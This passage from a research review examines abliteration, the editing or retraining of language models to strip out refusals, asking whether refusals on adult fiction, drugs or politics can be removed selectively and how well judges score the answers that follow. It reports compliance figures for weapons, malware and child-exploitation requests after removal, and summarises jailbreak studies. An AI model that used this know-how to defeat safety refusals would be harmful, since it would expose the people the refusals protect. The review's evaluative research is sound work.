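| Inappropriate topics | 2.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
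| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 8.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |

Joad and colleagues say that these directions "transfer poorly", but the results don't show that refusals on inappropriate topics can be removed while leaving the rest in place. Each set supplied roughly a tenth of the test requests, so a direction that ended every refusal in its own set and no others would score about 10%. The direction for inappropriate topics scored about 1% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen, so it can't have ended most of the refusals even in its own category.

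The crime direction did work on Qwen, but it also ended many refusals on other subjects. It ended nearly half of all refusals, including 30% of those unrelated to safety. On Gemma it ended 14% of refusals, which could be mostly refusals of crime requests. Joad and colleagues don't break that figure down by category, so we can't tell whether the removal was fairly selective or general but weak.

The paper also reports that a direction from a mixture of requests ended 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, and presents this as evidence of a common core. The conclusion is reasonable, but the figures don't fit the mixture described. The paper says it was drawn evenly from all 11 sets, and the appendix gives averages of only 35% to 46% for that mixture. The higher figures match other mixtures it tested.

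### Recognising harm and refusing it

Some of this makes more sense if the model refuses in two stages, first recognising that a request is harmful and then declining it. Researchers have looked for these stages with sparse autoencoders, which are separate programs that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as violence or legal language.

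When Joad and colleagues ranked features by how strongly they distinguished refused requests from answered ones, any two of their 11 sets shared between 731 and 977 of the top thousand. (They also claim that about 880 features were in the top thousand for all 11 sets. This can't be right, because some pairs of sets shared fewer than that.)

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested what the shared features do in two fairly small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used seven categories of harmful request that both models usually refuse, including adult content, child abuse, physical harm and illegal activity. For each category, they found the 20 features that contributed most to refusal. Seven of these features were common to all the categories in Gemma, and ten in Llama.

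Suppressing the common features produced far more harmful answers than suppressing the features specific to a different category. It also had a larger effect than suppressing a category's own specific features, which Yeo and colleagues found surprising. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone did very little.

The specific features still affect refusal, because they help activate the common ones. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed them, activity in the common features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for features chosen at random. They infer that the specific features represent kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs, and activate a common set of features that produces the refusal. Consistent with this, Orr found that after removal, models often warned that a request was dangerous and then fulfilled it, so they could still recognise harm but no longer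 refused because of it.

This picture supports the claim of shared machinery, but it also suggests how refusals might be removed selectively. If each subject has its own recognition stage, someone could in principle interfere with the recognition of one subject and leave refusals on the others intact. So far this has not worked well. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports an attempt to split the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into parts that match different categories. In one test, suppressing one of these parts lowered outright refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the replies were deflections, and only 10% were neither refusals nor deflections. The change also affected refusals in a category it did not target.

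Models may also differ in what triggers their refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models and found that refusal depended on signs of harm in two of them and on moral content more broadly in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. This difference could matter a good deal for sexual material, because a model that responds to harm might treat a love scene between adults quite differently from abuse material, while one that responds to anything morally charged might refuse both through the same mechanism. Whether the two kinds of refusal can be separated would then depend on the model.

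### From adult fiction to abuse material

The most worrying form of the argument is that someone who wants a model to write adult fiction will end up with one that also produces child abuse material. Orr's experiment shows that removing refusals in general has this effect. Orr used a method that was not aimed at any one category to remove refusals from the five models and from a sixth that its makers had already trained to be uncensored. The six models then complied with 54 of 60 requests involving child exploitation, up from 10.

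Neither Orr nor any of the other researchers tried to remove only the refusals on adult fiction. A careful attempt might preserve the refusals on abuse material, just as the best variant in *Refusal Steering* preserved nearly all safety refusals.

The one hint that a narrower removal might be feasible comes from a side experiment by Joad and colleagues. They compared a model's direction for refusing harmful requests with its direction for mistakenly refusing harmless ones. The two were almost at right angles, with an average similarity of about 0.10. If refusing to write a love scene is a mistake of this kind, it may be possible to correct it without affecting refusals of abuse material. But the direction for mistaken refusals was less stable, and the independent check on it used only 23 such refusals.

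Yeo and colleagues suppressed all 20 features for each category and found that, in both models, adult content and child abuse produced the fewest harmful answers of the seven categories. They suggest this is because the requests are extreme. The result is some evidence that refusals of sexual requests are harder to remove than others. However, their score counts harmful answers, and a vague, irrelevant or garbled reply lowers it as much as a refusal does. The low scores could therefore mean that the models stopped refusing but wrote nothing explicit.

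### Why near-total compliance doesn't settle the matter

"Harder to remove" and "less clean" are different claims, and Alice's figures bear on them differently. After removal, the five safety-trained models complied with 539 of 550 requests, or 98.0%. If refusals on harmful subjects were hard to remove, many of them would have survived. The results by category, which include the sixth model, were:

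| Category | Complied before | Complied after |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 11.7% | 100% |
| Chemical weapons | 14.2% | 100% |
| Malware | 26.7% | 100% |
| Biological weapons | 12.5% | 99.2% |
| Violent extremism | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Child exploitation | 16.7% | 90.0% |

None of these categories covers recreational drugs, sexual content between adults or gore. But developers presumably take at least as much care over nerve agents and child abuse as over those subjects. If refusals there are so easy to remove, it would be surprising if refusals on drugs were harder to remove. The two lowest rates are in the categories closest to sexual content and violence, but they amount to only 13 replies. Orr attributes them to models misreading the request or giving a sanitised answer, not to remaining refusals.

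These figures don't count against the claim that removal is less clean, because compliance is mainly a measure of the first test. Orr acknowledges not checking whether the answers were factually correct or would work in practice. For anyone who wanted to keep some refusals, compliance of at least 90% in every category means the removal failed the third test. A model that lost its refusals on phishing but kept those on child exploitation would have scored lower in Alice's test, even though the removal would have been cleaner.

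The contrast with politics partly reflects different aims. Orr set out to see whether safety refusals could be removed altogether, while *Refusal Steering* chose its variant to keep them. Politics would look like the harder subject if judged by compliance alone, but that mostly shows that rates from different methods and judges aren't comparable.

### Whether political refusals stand apart

The last step in the argument is that political refusals have a narrower basis than other refusals. Results from the large Qwen model in *Refusal Steering* and from Qwen3-8B support this. Qwen3-8B still refused many political questions after Frank suppressed its safety direction, so political and safety refusals cannot depend entirely on the same direction.

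Refusals can also differ in whether they depend on a request's topic or on how harmful the request seems. Karne's test suggests that refusals of harmful requests depend on apparent harm, since the model answered 53% of these requests when they were worded indirectly and 2% when they were worded bluntly. If censorship depends on topic and safety refusals depend on apparent harm, the two may be separable at the stage where the model recognizes what to refuse, even if they share the same mechanism for declining.

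However, some refusals of political requests are ordinary safety refusals, such as declining to write election disinformation, and these are likely to rely on the same mechanisms as refusals about fraud or drugs. All 11 of Joad and colleagues' sets include politics and law, which is consistent with this. So the argument is stronger for state censorship of particular events than for politics in general.

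None of these experiments supplies the missing direct comparison with politics. Joad and colleagues never tested politics on its own, and neither Yeo and colleagues' seven categories nor Alice's six include it. The nearest substitute is a rough comparison of spillover:

spillover = refusals lost on other subjects / refusals on those subjects before

In *Refusal Steering*, the spillover onto harmful requests from removing political refusals was 0% in the large Qwen model, and 20% and 44% in the two small ones. Joad and colleagues' crime direction was the only single-category safety direction in their table that had much effect on more than one model. Its corresponding figures are 14%, 39% and 48%, which somewhat misstate the spillover because they include the crime requests themselves.

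Removing refusals was cleaner on politics, but the ranges overlap, and the comparison is tilted towards politics because only that experiment included an attempt to limit the damage. A fair test would start with a model that refuses on all these subjects, remove the refusals on one subject at a time with the same effort to keep the others, and measure how each removal affects refusals on the other subjects.

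## What a model never learned cannot be released

Shared machinery could explain why refusals on several harmful subjects disappear together, but not why the answers that replace them should be poor. Gaps in the model's knowledge would explain poor answers. Removing refusals can only expose what a model already knows, and developers filter sexual, violent and dangerous text out of pretraining data. A model that stops refusing on these subjects therefore has little knowledge to answer with. By contrast, it learned many political facts in pretraining and merely withholds them.

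The argument is strongest for specialised technical knowledge that developers have a reason to filter, which may include how to make a drug. It is weaker for drug safety, sex and gore. Most of the good evidence comes from biology and medicine, and nobody seems to have tested the argument on recreational drugs.

### What removal can expose

The claim that removing refusals adds no knowledge has good support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes the view that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that pretraining gives a model its abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. On this view, abliteration only exposes the abilities a model already has, which may be many or almost none.

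This argument applies in full only to a model that nobody has retrained and that is answering from memory. Removing refusals by training a model further on compliant answers can also teach it new facts. A user can also supply the missing information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested models that had not been trained on most of the relevant biology, using 1,000 questions about research papers. The models did well once the prompt included the summary of the paper that contained the answer.

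A model can also refuse questions it doesn't know how to answer. Rathi and Radford hid medical words from models during pretraining, then trained them to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. These models refused health questions about twice as often as a model with normal pretraining, but didn't refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The researchers suggest that the models only had to tell unfamiliar text from familiar. Removing refusals like these would uncover very little medical knowledge.

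The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. If the same is true of sexual text, a model that had read very little of it might recognise the subject but struggle to tell a love scene from abuse material. That would make it harder to remove the refusal on love scenes while keeping the one on abuse material, though this is a guess based on a medical experiment.

### What developers leave out

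According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some filtering of training data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned it publicly. But none of the developers they cite gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the results. So outsiders can't tell how much erotica, horror fiction or writing about drugs most models were trained on.

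Filters also miss some harmful text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* that the datasets are too large for developers to be sure they have removed every harmful passage. Even a small amount of missed text can matter. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

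A stricter filter discards more harmless text. The keyword filter O'Brien and colleagues used removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents to catch one narrow area of biology. Commercial developers may be reluctant to lose that much, particularly if they had to filter for several subjects.

Filtering probably affects drug questions unevenly. Developers have no obvious reason to remove information about overdoses, doses and dangerous combinations, which is ordinary medicine, but they have much more reason to remove instructions for making drugs. If they filter this way, a model with its refusals removed should answer poorly about manufacture but not about safer use. GPT-4.1 scored 88% on the yes-or-no safety questions in HRIPBench, which suggests that at least one model knows a fair amount about safer use.

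### The flinch study

For sex and violence, the most direct evidence is *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want*, an article that Morgin.ai published on its website in April 2026. The work began when the team trained an uncensored model to imitate Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, so that they could bet on which words she would use at briefings. This failed because the model kept softening her language.

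The team then measured how likely various models were to use charged words. *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, by llmmadness, explains that a model can avoid a charged word without refusing, by giving it only a fraction of the probability that a model trained on open data would. The team calls this gap the flinch. As a made-up example, if one model gives a word a 20% chance of coming next and another gives it 1%, the second will rarely write it, even though it never refuses.

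The study covered seven pretrained models from five developers. The charged words fell into six categories: slurs, sexual words, violent words, and words hostile to China, to America and to Europe. Models trained on filtered data gave much lower probabilities to slurs, sexual words and violent words than models trained on unfiltered data did. An uncensored version of a Qwen model gave charged words slightly lower probabilities than the original did.

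As the argument implies, removing Qwen's refusals did not bring the words back. One reader gave the natural explanation in a discussion of the article on frontpage, a site that copies threads from the programmers' forum Hacker News: a model that has seen only a little smut or hate speech can't write it at full strength just because it has stopped refusing.

However, the study has not been peer reviewed, and readers in the same discussion found problems with it. One pointed out that it includes no neutral words for comparison. If models also "flinch" at *sausage* or *cauliflower*, a score above zero doesn't mean much.

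Another reader questioned the baseline. The article opens with the sentence "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse", where the expected word is *deportation*. Morgin.ai's Qwen model rated *financial* more likely. That word makes no sense in the full sentence, but models of this kind predict each word only from the words before it, and "the family faces immediate financial" is a good start to a sentence about hardship.

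Missing knowledge also explains the example poorly. *Deportation* is an ordinary word in news reports, and a filter aimed at sexual, violent or dangerous text would be unlikely to remove it. If the model had read too little of such language, training it on Leavitt's briefings should have helped, yet llmmadness reports that no amount of this training worked. Something else probably kept the model from using the word, such as habits from post-training that removing refusals doesn't change. The models also differ in many ways besides filtering, including their age and the mix of text they learned from.

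The study found large gaps for slurs, sex and violence, but political words were affected too. One reader noticed that Google's Gemma models avoided words hostile to Europe more than words hostile to China or America. The study did not measure the quality of answers. A model could write a good love scene in mild words, and a correct answer about an overdose needs no charged words. None of the study's six categories covers drugs.

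### What missing knowledge does to answers

Rathi and Radford did measure answers. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. For some models they removed whole documents about medicine, and for others only the medical words and phrases, wherever they appeared.

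They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The largest models trained without the removed documents predicted medical text only as well as ordinary models trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing words and phrases instead lowered the equivalent compute to less than a seven-thousandth.

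They then asked the largest models common health questions and had a judge model score the replies. The models with medical words removed gave much less relevant, coherent and correct replies. The paper's text gives the loss of correctness as a factor of 10, while a caption gives it as up to 20. Some replies repeated themselves, including one that began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then repeated the word "bacteria". Others read well but were false, such as one that listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

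This is the best evidence that a model can produce fluent nonsense about a subject simply because it never learned about it. None of these models had their refusals removed, so such answers need not come from damage done by removing refusals. But filtering whole documents out of the training data did less harm, and most research on filtering has removed whole documents. If developers do the same, the milder result is the better guide to their models.

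*Deep Ignorance* tested larger models on material closer to real weapons. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on topics such as altering viruses and the history of bioweapons. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on a test where they couldn't compare the possible answers, and did no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The study tested only proxies for knowledge about biological weapons, and didn't cover recreational drugs. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment is closer to drugs because it covers how substances affect the body, but it doesn't test drug questions separately.

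Measuring what a model doesn't know is also hard. On the standard four-option test of this biology, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Showing that an uncensored model lacks knowledge about drugs would require similar precautions.

### Telling missing knowledge from withheld knowledge

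O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models further on general encyclopedia text. The filtered models learned no more about the forbidden biology from it. In models that had learned the biology and then been trained to suppress it, the suppression quickly stopped working. This suggests that if a little unrelated training brings an answer back, the answer had been suppressed rather than never learned.

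Relevant text is a harder test, and here the results conflict. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed substantial resistance to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text (a token is a word or part of a word). Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtered models caught up far sooner. They again used medicine, and counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

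| Treatment | 113 million weights | About 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then scrambling medical knowledge after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Removing words and phrases | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

For the treatment in the last row, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. This raised the amount of text needed about twentyfold for the larger model, with little harm to its general ability. Its ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell somewhat more.

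A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. The filtered models may have quickly picked up mostly the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which would improve their predictions without making their answers correct. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on factual questions, so their result is better evidence of whether facts left out of training stay missing.

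Their result may not carry over to every subject. They think the main obstacle to restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous biology is getting good text to train on, since the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Erotica and horror fiction are easy to find, so even if a developer had filtered them out thoroughly, someone who removed refusals by further training could put much of the missing material back.

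### Facts and habits

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, from general tendencies such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering training data works on knowledge but not on tendencies, because a model doesn't need any particular fact to be offensive. Consistent with this, earlier experiments found that models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained with it.

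Bengio and colleagues make a similar point more cautiously, saying that filtering may be better at preventing complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. Casper contributed to both publications, so this is not independent support.

On this distinction, the argument from missing knowledge should be strongest for drug manufacture, which depends on exact facts, and much weaker for sex and gore. A model trained on ordinary novels, news reports and medical texts has learned what bodies are like and what injuries do to them. It may still write tame or clichéd scenes, because its training data included few good examples of anything stronger. The flinch study suggests this, but a dull love scene is a much less serious failure than a false answer about a dose.

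### Pretraining that protects refusals

Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of removing it, and this seems to affect how well refusals survive. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, worked with versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, that differed in their pretraining recipe. They took six of these and four widely used open-weight models. (Their introduction counts seven and three.) For each one they made a second version by suppressing one direction in its activations, then gave all 20 systems the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The results for the six recipes were:

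| Pretraining recipe | Refusals of harmful prompts after removal |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones | Fell a lot, from the highest starting point |
| The same, plus labels marking harmful material | Changed little |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus examples of refusals | Fell less |
| All of these together | Changed least |

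To check how refusals were counted, two people labelled the replies of all 20 systems to ten of the prompts, and they agreed on 195 of 200. Labels from ChatGPT-5, used as a judge model, had a correlation of about 0.98 with theirs. A search for stock phrases reached only about 0.75, partly because it counted harmless answers with disclaimers as refusals. This is a small check, but it is more than many such studies do.

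Filtering alone did not protect refusals. The recipes that did best taught the model about harmful subjects in a rewritten form, which gave it more relevant knowledge as well as sturdier refusals. If developers adopt such recipes, more refusals on harmful subjects might survive removal than in Orr's results, where compliance was near-total, but the answers the model did give might be better informed.

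I would not put much weight on the ranking, though.

As the paper describes it, the procedure subtracts each group's average before looking for the direction, which discards the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Some refusals may have survived because the removal was weak. Qwen3, one of the ordinary models, lost no refusals, although earlier work had found Qwen2.5 highly susceptible. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from the same family of recipes and found that filtered models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. Agnihotri and colleagues counted only refusals, so we can't tell from their results whether the new answers were any good.

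### Whether political facts are merely withheld

The last part of the argument is that models have learned the political facts they withhold. This is clearly right for some facts, because DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often contained sensitive material that its answers left out.

It is less clear whether models have suppressed answers to political questions in general. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* relays an Associated Press story about a report on chatbots that won't criticise the leaders of repressive governments. The board behind the report could not determine the cause. It suggested that companies might have weighed the risks and liabilities, or that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data. If the cause is biased training data, there may be no suppressed answer to recover. A model that learned about an event mainly from official accounts would keep repeating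 them after its refusals were removed.

Governments can therefore filter a model's training data without touching the model, by censoring what people publish. This matters less for Tiananmen, which historians and journalists outside China have covered at length, than for a local protest that hardly anyone abroad wrote about. Drug topics vary in the same way. Public-health bodies widely publish advice on recognising an overdose, in many languages, so a model is likely to have learned it. On this argument, removing refusals should leave the model's answer about overdoses roughly as intact as its account of Tiananmen.

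## Incoherent, empty and false answers to formerly refused questions

A model that never learned a subject will still answer questions on it badly after its refusals are removed. Even if it has learned the subject, it can answer badly because the removal damaged it or because it still avoids the question in other ways.

Suppose someone asks a model whether it is dangerous to drink alcohol while taking a certain sedative, and the true answer is yes. The model used to refuse and now replies, but the reply can fail in four ways:

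1. It can be broken text, such as one phrase repeated until the reply runs out of room.
2. It can be empty. The model agrees to help, perhaps enthusiastically, and then says nothing useful.
3. It can be a deflection, such as a list of ways to relax without drugs.
4. It can be a fluent falsehood, such as a confident statement that the two are safe together.

A search for apologies counts all four replies as successes. The falsehood is the failure most likely to hurt the person asking, and only someone who already knows the answer can spot it, whereas anyone can see that broken text is useless.

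Nearly all the evidence on these failures comes from tests that mix many harmful subjects or from tests on harmless subjects. Hardly any of it covers drugs, sexual content or violence separately.

### Broken text

Broken text seems to be rare when the edit is moderate. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, made 42 edited versions of ten open-weight models and sent each version 972 harmful prompts. An automatic check flagged at most 0.6% of any version's replies as blank, repetitive or mostly made of unprintable characters. Young had selected edits that barely changed how the models began their answers to harmless requests, which probably excluded many of the most destructive edits.

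Stronger or cruder interventions do worse. Frank's intervention on Qwen3-8B garbled about a fifth of the model's replies. Young also cites work by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose in which plain suppression of the refusal direction made a model with an unusual internal design write nonsense, while a more careful version kept it coherent. In these cases the broken text depended on the model and the method, and there is no sign that the subject of the question mattered.

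Young's low figure may miss some failures, though. Young turned off the models' written reasoning, so the test would not have caught a model getting stuck in a loop while reasoning. Young also stopped every reply after 512 tokens (a few hundred words). About 66% of the replies that weren't refusals reached that limit, and any that would have become incoherent later still counted as sound.

### Agreeing without helping

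Researchers first studied empty replies in connection with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published jailbreak that supposedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but got mostly empty or incoherent replies. In another of their examples, the reply to a request for help spreading lewd pictures consisted of laughter, a remark that the request was fun, and fragments of the question. Two existing automated judges rated this reply a complete success.

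Their alternative, StrongREJECT, is a set of 313 prompts together with a judge model that scores the replies. The judge records whether the reply refuses (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and how convincing it is. The two ratings are then rescaled, so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, and combined:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose a reply to the sedative question doesn't refuse, and the judge gives it 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing. The rescaled ratings are 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 1 × (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. If the judge had given it the lowest rating for both, its score would be 0, the same as a refusal.

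To check the scores, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models, including one uncensored model. The table compares three automated judges with the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column leaves out replies the human raters considered worthless.

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error | Average error, replies of some use |
|---|---|---|---|
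| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Judge model asked only about refusal | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The search for refusal phrases overrated the replies by almost half the scale. When Souly and colleagues used it to rank jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 Turbo by effectiveness, its ranking was somewhat negatively correlated with the human ranking. StrongREJECT did much better overall, but mainly because it was better at identifying worthless replies. On replies that were of some use, it was only slightly more accurate than a judge that checked only for refusals.

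The prompts cover six categories, including illegal goods and services, violence, and sexual content, with at least 50 prompts in each. Researchers could therefore score an uncensored model separately on each category, but the main results pool all six. The prompts ask for information that a person with internet access could find within an hour. This suits questions about drugs but leaves out most of what people want from a model that writes adult fiction or horror. Such writing has no reference answer, and the likely failure is a dull, evasive scene.

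Jailbreaks can produce empty replies by confusing the model. Changing the weights need not do this, but the changed model may still agree to tasks it can't do well. Young cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which a weight edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on computer-security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also cites work by Carleo and colleagues in which edited coding models complied with requests to write flawed code, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

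### Deflections and late warnings

Young's main test gives a rough idea of how often an edited model neither refuses nor helps. For the 32 larger edited models, Young took the replies that one judge model, WildGuard, had not labelled as refusals and passed them to a second judge, the HarmBench classifier. It labelled 75.1% of these replies as harmful, leaving 24.9% that were labelled neither as refusals nor as harmful.

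The contents of the other quarter are less clear. Since broken text was so rare, nearly all of these replies must have been readable. Some were presumably empty or deflected the request. Others may have been harmless but reasonable answers, or answers that reached the length limit before they got to the point, and the classifier will have made some mistakes. Because the test mixed many kinds of harm, it can't show whether deflection is more common on some subjects than others. The closest thing to evidence by subject is the handful of misread or sanitised answers that Orr found on child exploitation and violent extremism.

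A search for stock phrases can miss deflections. Young cites an unreviewed report by a practitioner in which such a search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts, while a judge model found more than 33. Young expected the same pattern, but the phrase search and WildGuard found nearly the same average refusal rate across the 42 edited models in the first 100 tokens of the replies. For individual models, the two rates differed by about 7 percentage points, in either direction.

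On the full replies, the phrase search gave a refusal rate about 8 points higher than WildGuard did. For eight edited models that other people had published, it counted 22.9% of replies as refusals, while WildGuard counted 6.4%. This seems to be because long answers often end with warnings and disclaimers, which the phrase search wrongly counts as refusals.

A good answer about mixing a sedative with alcohol should contain a warning, and a search for stock refusal phrases may count that answer as a refusal. The same search may count a deflection that contains none of those phrases as an answer. Someone who adjusted a model to score well on such a search could end up removing the warnings and keeping the deflections.

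### How far to trust the judges

Researchers often measure agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of replies on which the judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two judges agree on 80% of replies and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

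Young cites SorryBench for how well each method agrees with human labels. SorryBench reports a kappa of 0.37 for a phrase search, 0.61 for WildGuard, and about 0.81 for its own judge models trained for the task. So WildGuard is much better than a phrase search, but it still differs from people fairly often.

These judges may do worse on edited models. Agreement between WildGuard and the phrase search fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.40 on the 32 larger edited ones. WildGuard and another judge model agreed at 0.82 on edited models, but this is weak evidence that their labels are right, since two similar judges can make the same mistakes. Young did not have people check the labels, and acknowledges that nobody has validated WildGuard on the output of edited models.

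*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested several judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. One set included plain refusals, and the other left them out to concentrate on ambiguous cases. StrongREJECT and a method that splits each request into smaller criteria did well on both sets, but the judges did noticeably worse on the ambiguous one. Refusal removal gets rid of plain refusals, which are easy to label, so even if a judge looks reliable on an ordinary model, the replies left to judge afterwards are harder to label.

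The choice of measure can also change a conclusion. Young tested four editing methods on two large Qwen models, one newer than the other. One method worked better on the newer model when Young counted refusals, but all four worked less well on it when Young counted harmful answers with the HarmBench classifier.

Averaging over subjects can also hide opposite results. Young compared an older and a newer Gemma model after similar edits. On requests for malicious code, the newer model kept about 49 percentage points more of its refusals than the older one, averaged over three methods, but on the remaining prompts it kept about 7 points fewer. If results for code and for other subjects can differ this much, an average over mixed prompts is a poor guide to results for drugs or sexual content.

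Chance can also change refusal rates. Young repeated the editing procedure on two small models, changing little except the random starting point, and refusal rates typically moved by about 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25. A difference of that size between drugs and politics, measured once on each, would be weak evidence that the two topics differ.

### Convincing but wrong

None of these judges reliably measures whether an answer is true. StrongREJECT rates how convincing a reply is, so a detailed, confident statement that the sedative is safe with alcohol could get the top rating on both scales and a perfect score of 1.

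The judge's instructions, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), make this more likely. They require the judge to note any errors in the reply and to give the higher rating when unsure, but they include no correct answer for comparison. A judge model with accurate information on the subject may catch an error, but one without it will be unsure and give the higher rating. This rule makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous jailbreak, but not when the aim is to find out whether a person can rely on the answer.

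Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure correctness without judging dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions whose answers they already knew:

1. They tested an ordinary model on questions with known answers, such as 1,000 school mathematics problems.
2. They made the model refuse that subject, either by instructing it to or by training it on examples of refusals. After such training, Llama 3.1 70B refused 95.5% of the mathematics problems.
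3. They used one of eight methods to get past the refusals.
4. They checked how many of the answers were correct.

They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The accuracy afterwards covers only questions the model answered, so remaining refusals don't count as errors. If a model solved 90% of the problems at first and got 45% of its answers right afterwards, the tax would be 50%. Because the comparison starts from what the model could already do, gaps in its training data can't explain the loss.

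A variant of the design used a model's real refusals, trained by its developer. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to sound harmful, for example by asking for a number of bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. The strange wording alone might have made the problems harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

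The worst method cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while others barely reduced it. They were about equally good at getting an answer, so a researcher who counted only refusals would have missed the difference. The largest losses came from methods that substantially reworded the request.

Souly and colleagues had found something similar when they applied 37 jailbreaks to prompts for an uncensored model, which would have answered the prompts without them. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make this model's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions.

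### From prompts to altered weights

The 92% figure should not carry over to models with altered weights. A heavily reworded question may lose information that the model needs or bury it in distracting text, whereas someone who has changed the weights can ask the question directly. The jailbreaks that barely reduced accuracy are encouraging for refusal removal, because they show that, at least in this case, the model kept its knowledge of mathematics after it had learned to refuse the subject.

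However, changing the weights can itself do damage. If a pattern that marks a question as being about drugs also helps the model recall facts about drugs, suppressing it could produce falsehoods like those Frank found in Qwen3-8B's answers about Tiananmen. A jailbreak can't cause this damage because it doesn't change the weights.

One of the eight methods that Nikolić and colleagues tested does change the weights, by training the model further on ordinary questions and correct answers from the subject it had learned to refuse. This test favours retraining, because the model can practise the subject as well as unlearn the refusal. Someone who retrains a model to answer drug questions has to find answers to train it on, and if some are wrong, the model may learn those too.

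A closer test would be to train a model to refuse mathematics, edit its weights to remove the refusals without showing it any mathematical answers, and then measure the tax. The same test could be run with ordinary pharmacology, which has known answers and is much closer to what people ask about drugs. The artificial refusals might still be shallower than the ones developers train, so a low tax would be encouraging but not conclusive.

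### Retraining compared with weight editing

The two main ways of changing the weights seem to differ in how many falsehoods result. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, applied both to six models with between 4 and 14 billion weights. The models were tested on TruthfulQA, which checks for common falsehoods, and on TofuEval, which here counted how many of their summaries of 150 long dialogues contradicted or misreported the dialogue. The table shows the average share of false or inaccurate replies across the six models.

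| | Original | Retrained | Weights edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53% | 62% | 56% |
| Summaries | 34% | 76% | 33% |

Retraining more than doubled the share of inaccurate summaries, while weight editing left it about the same. The retrained models also lost about 13% of their general usefulness, compared with 2% for the weight-edited models.

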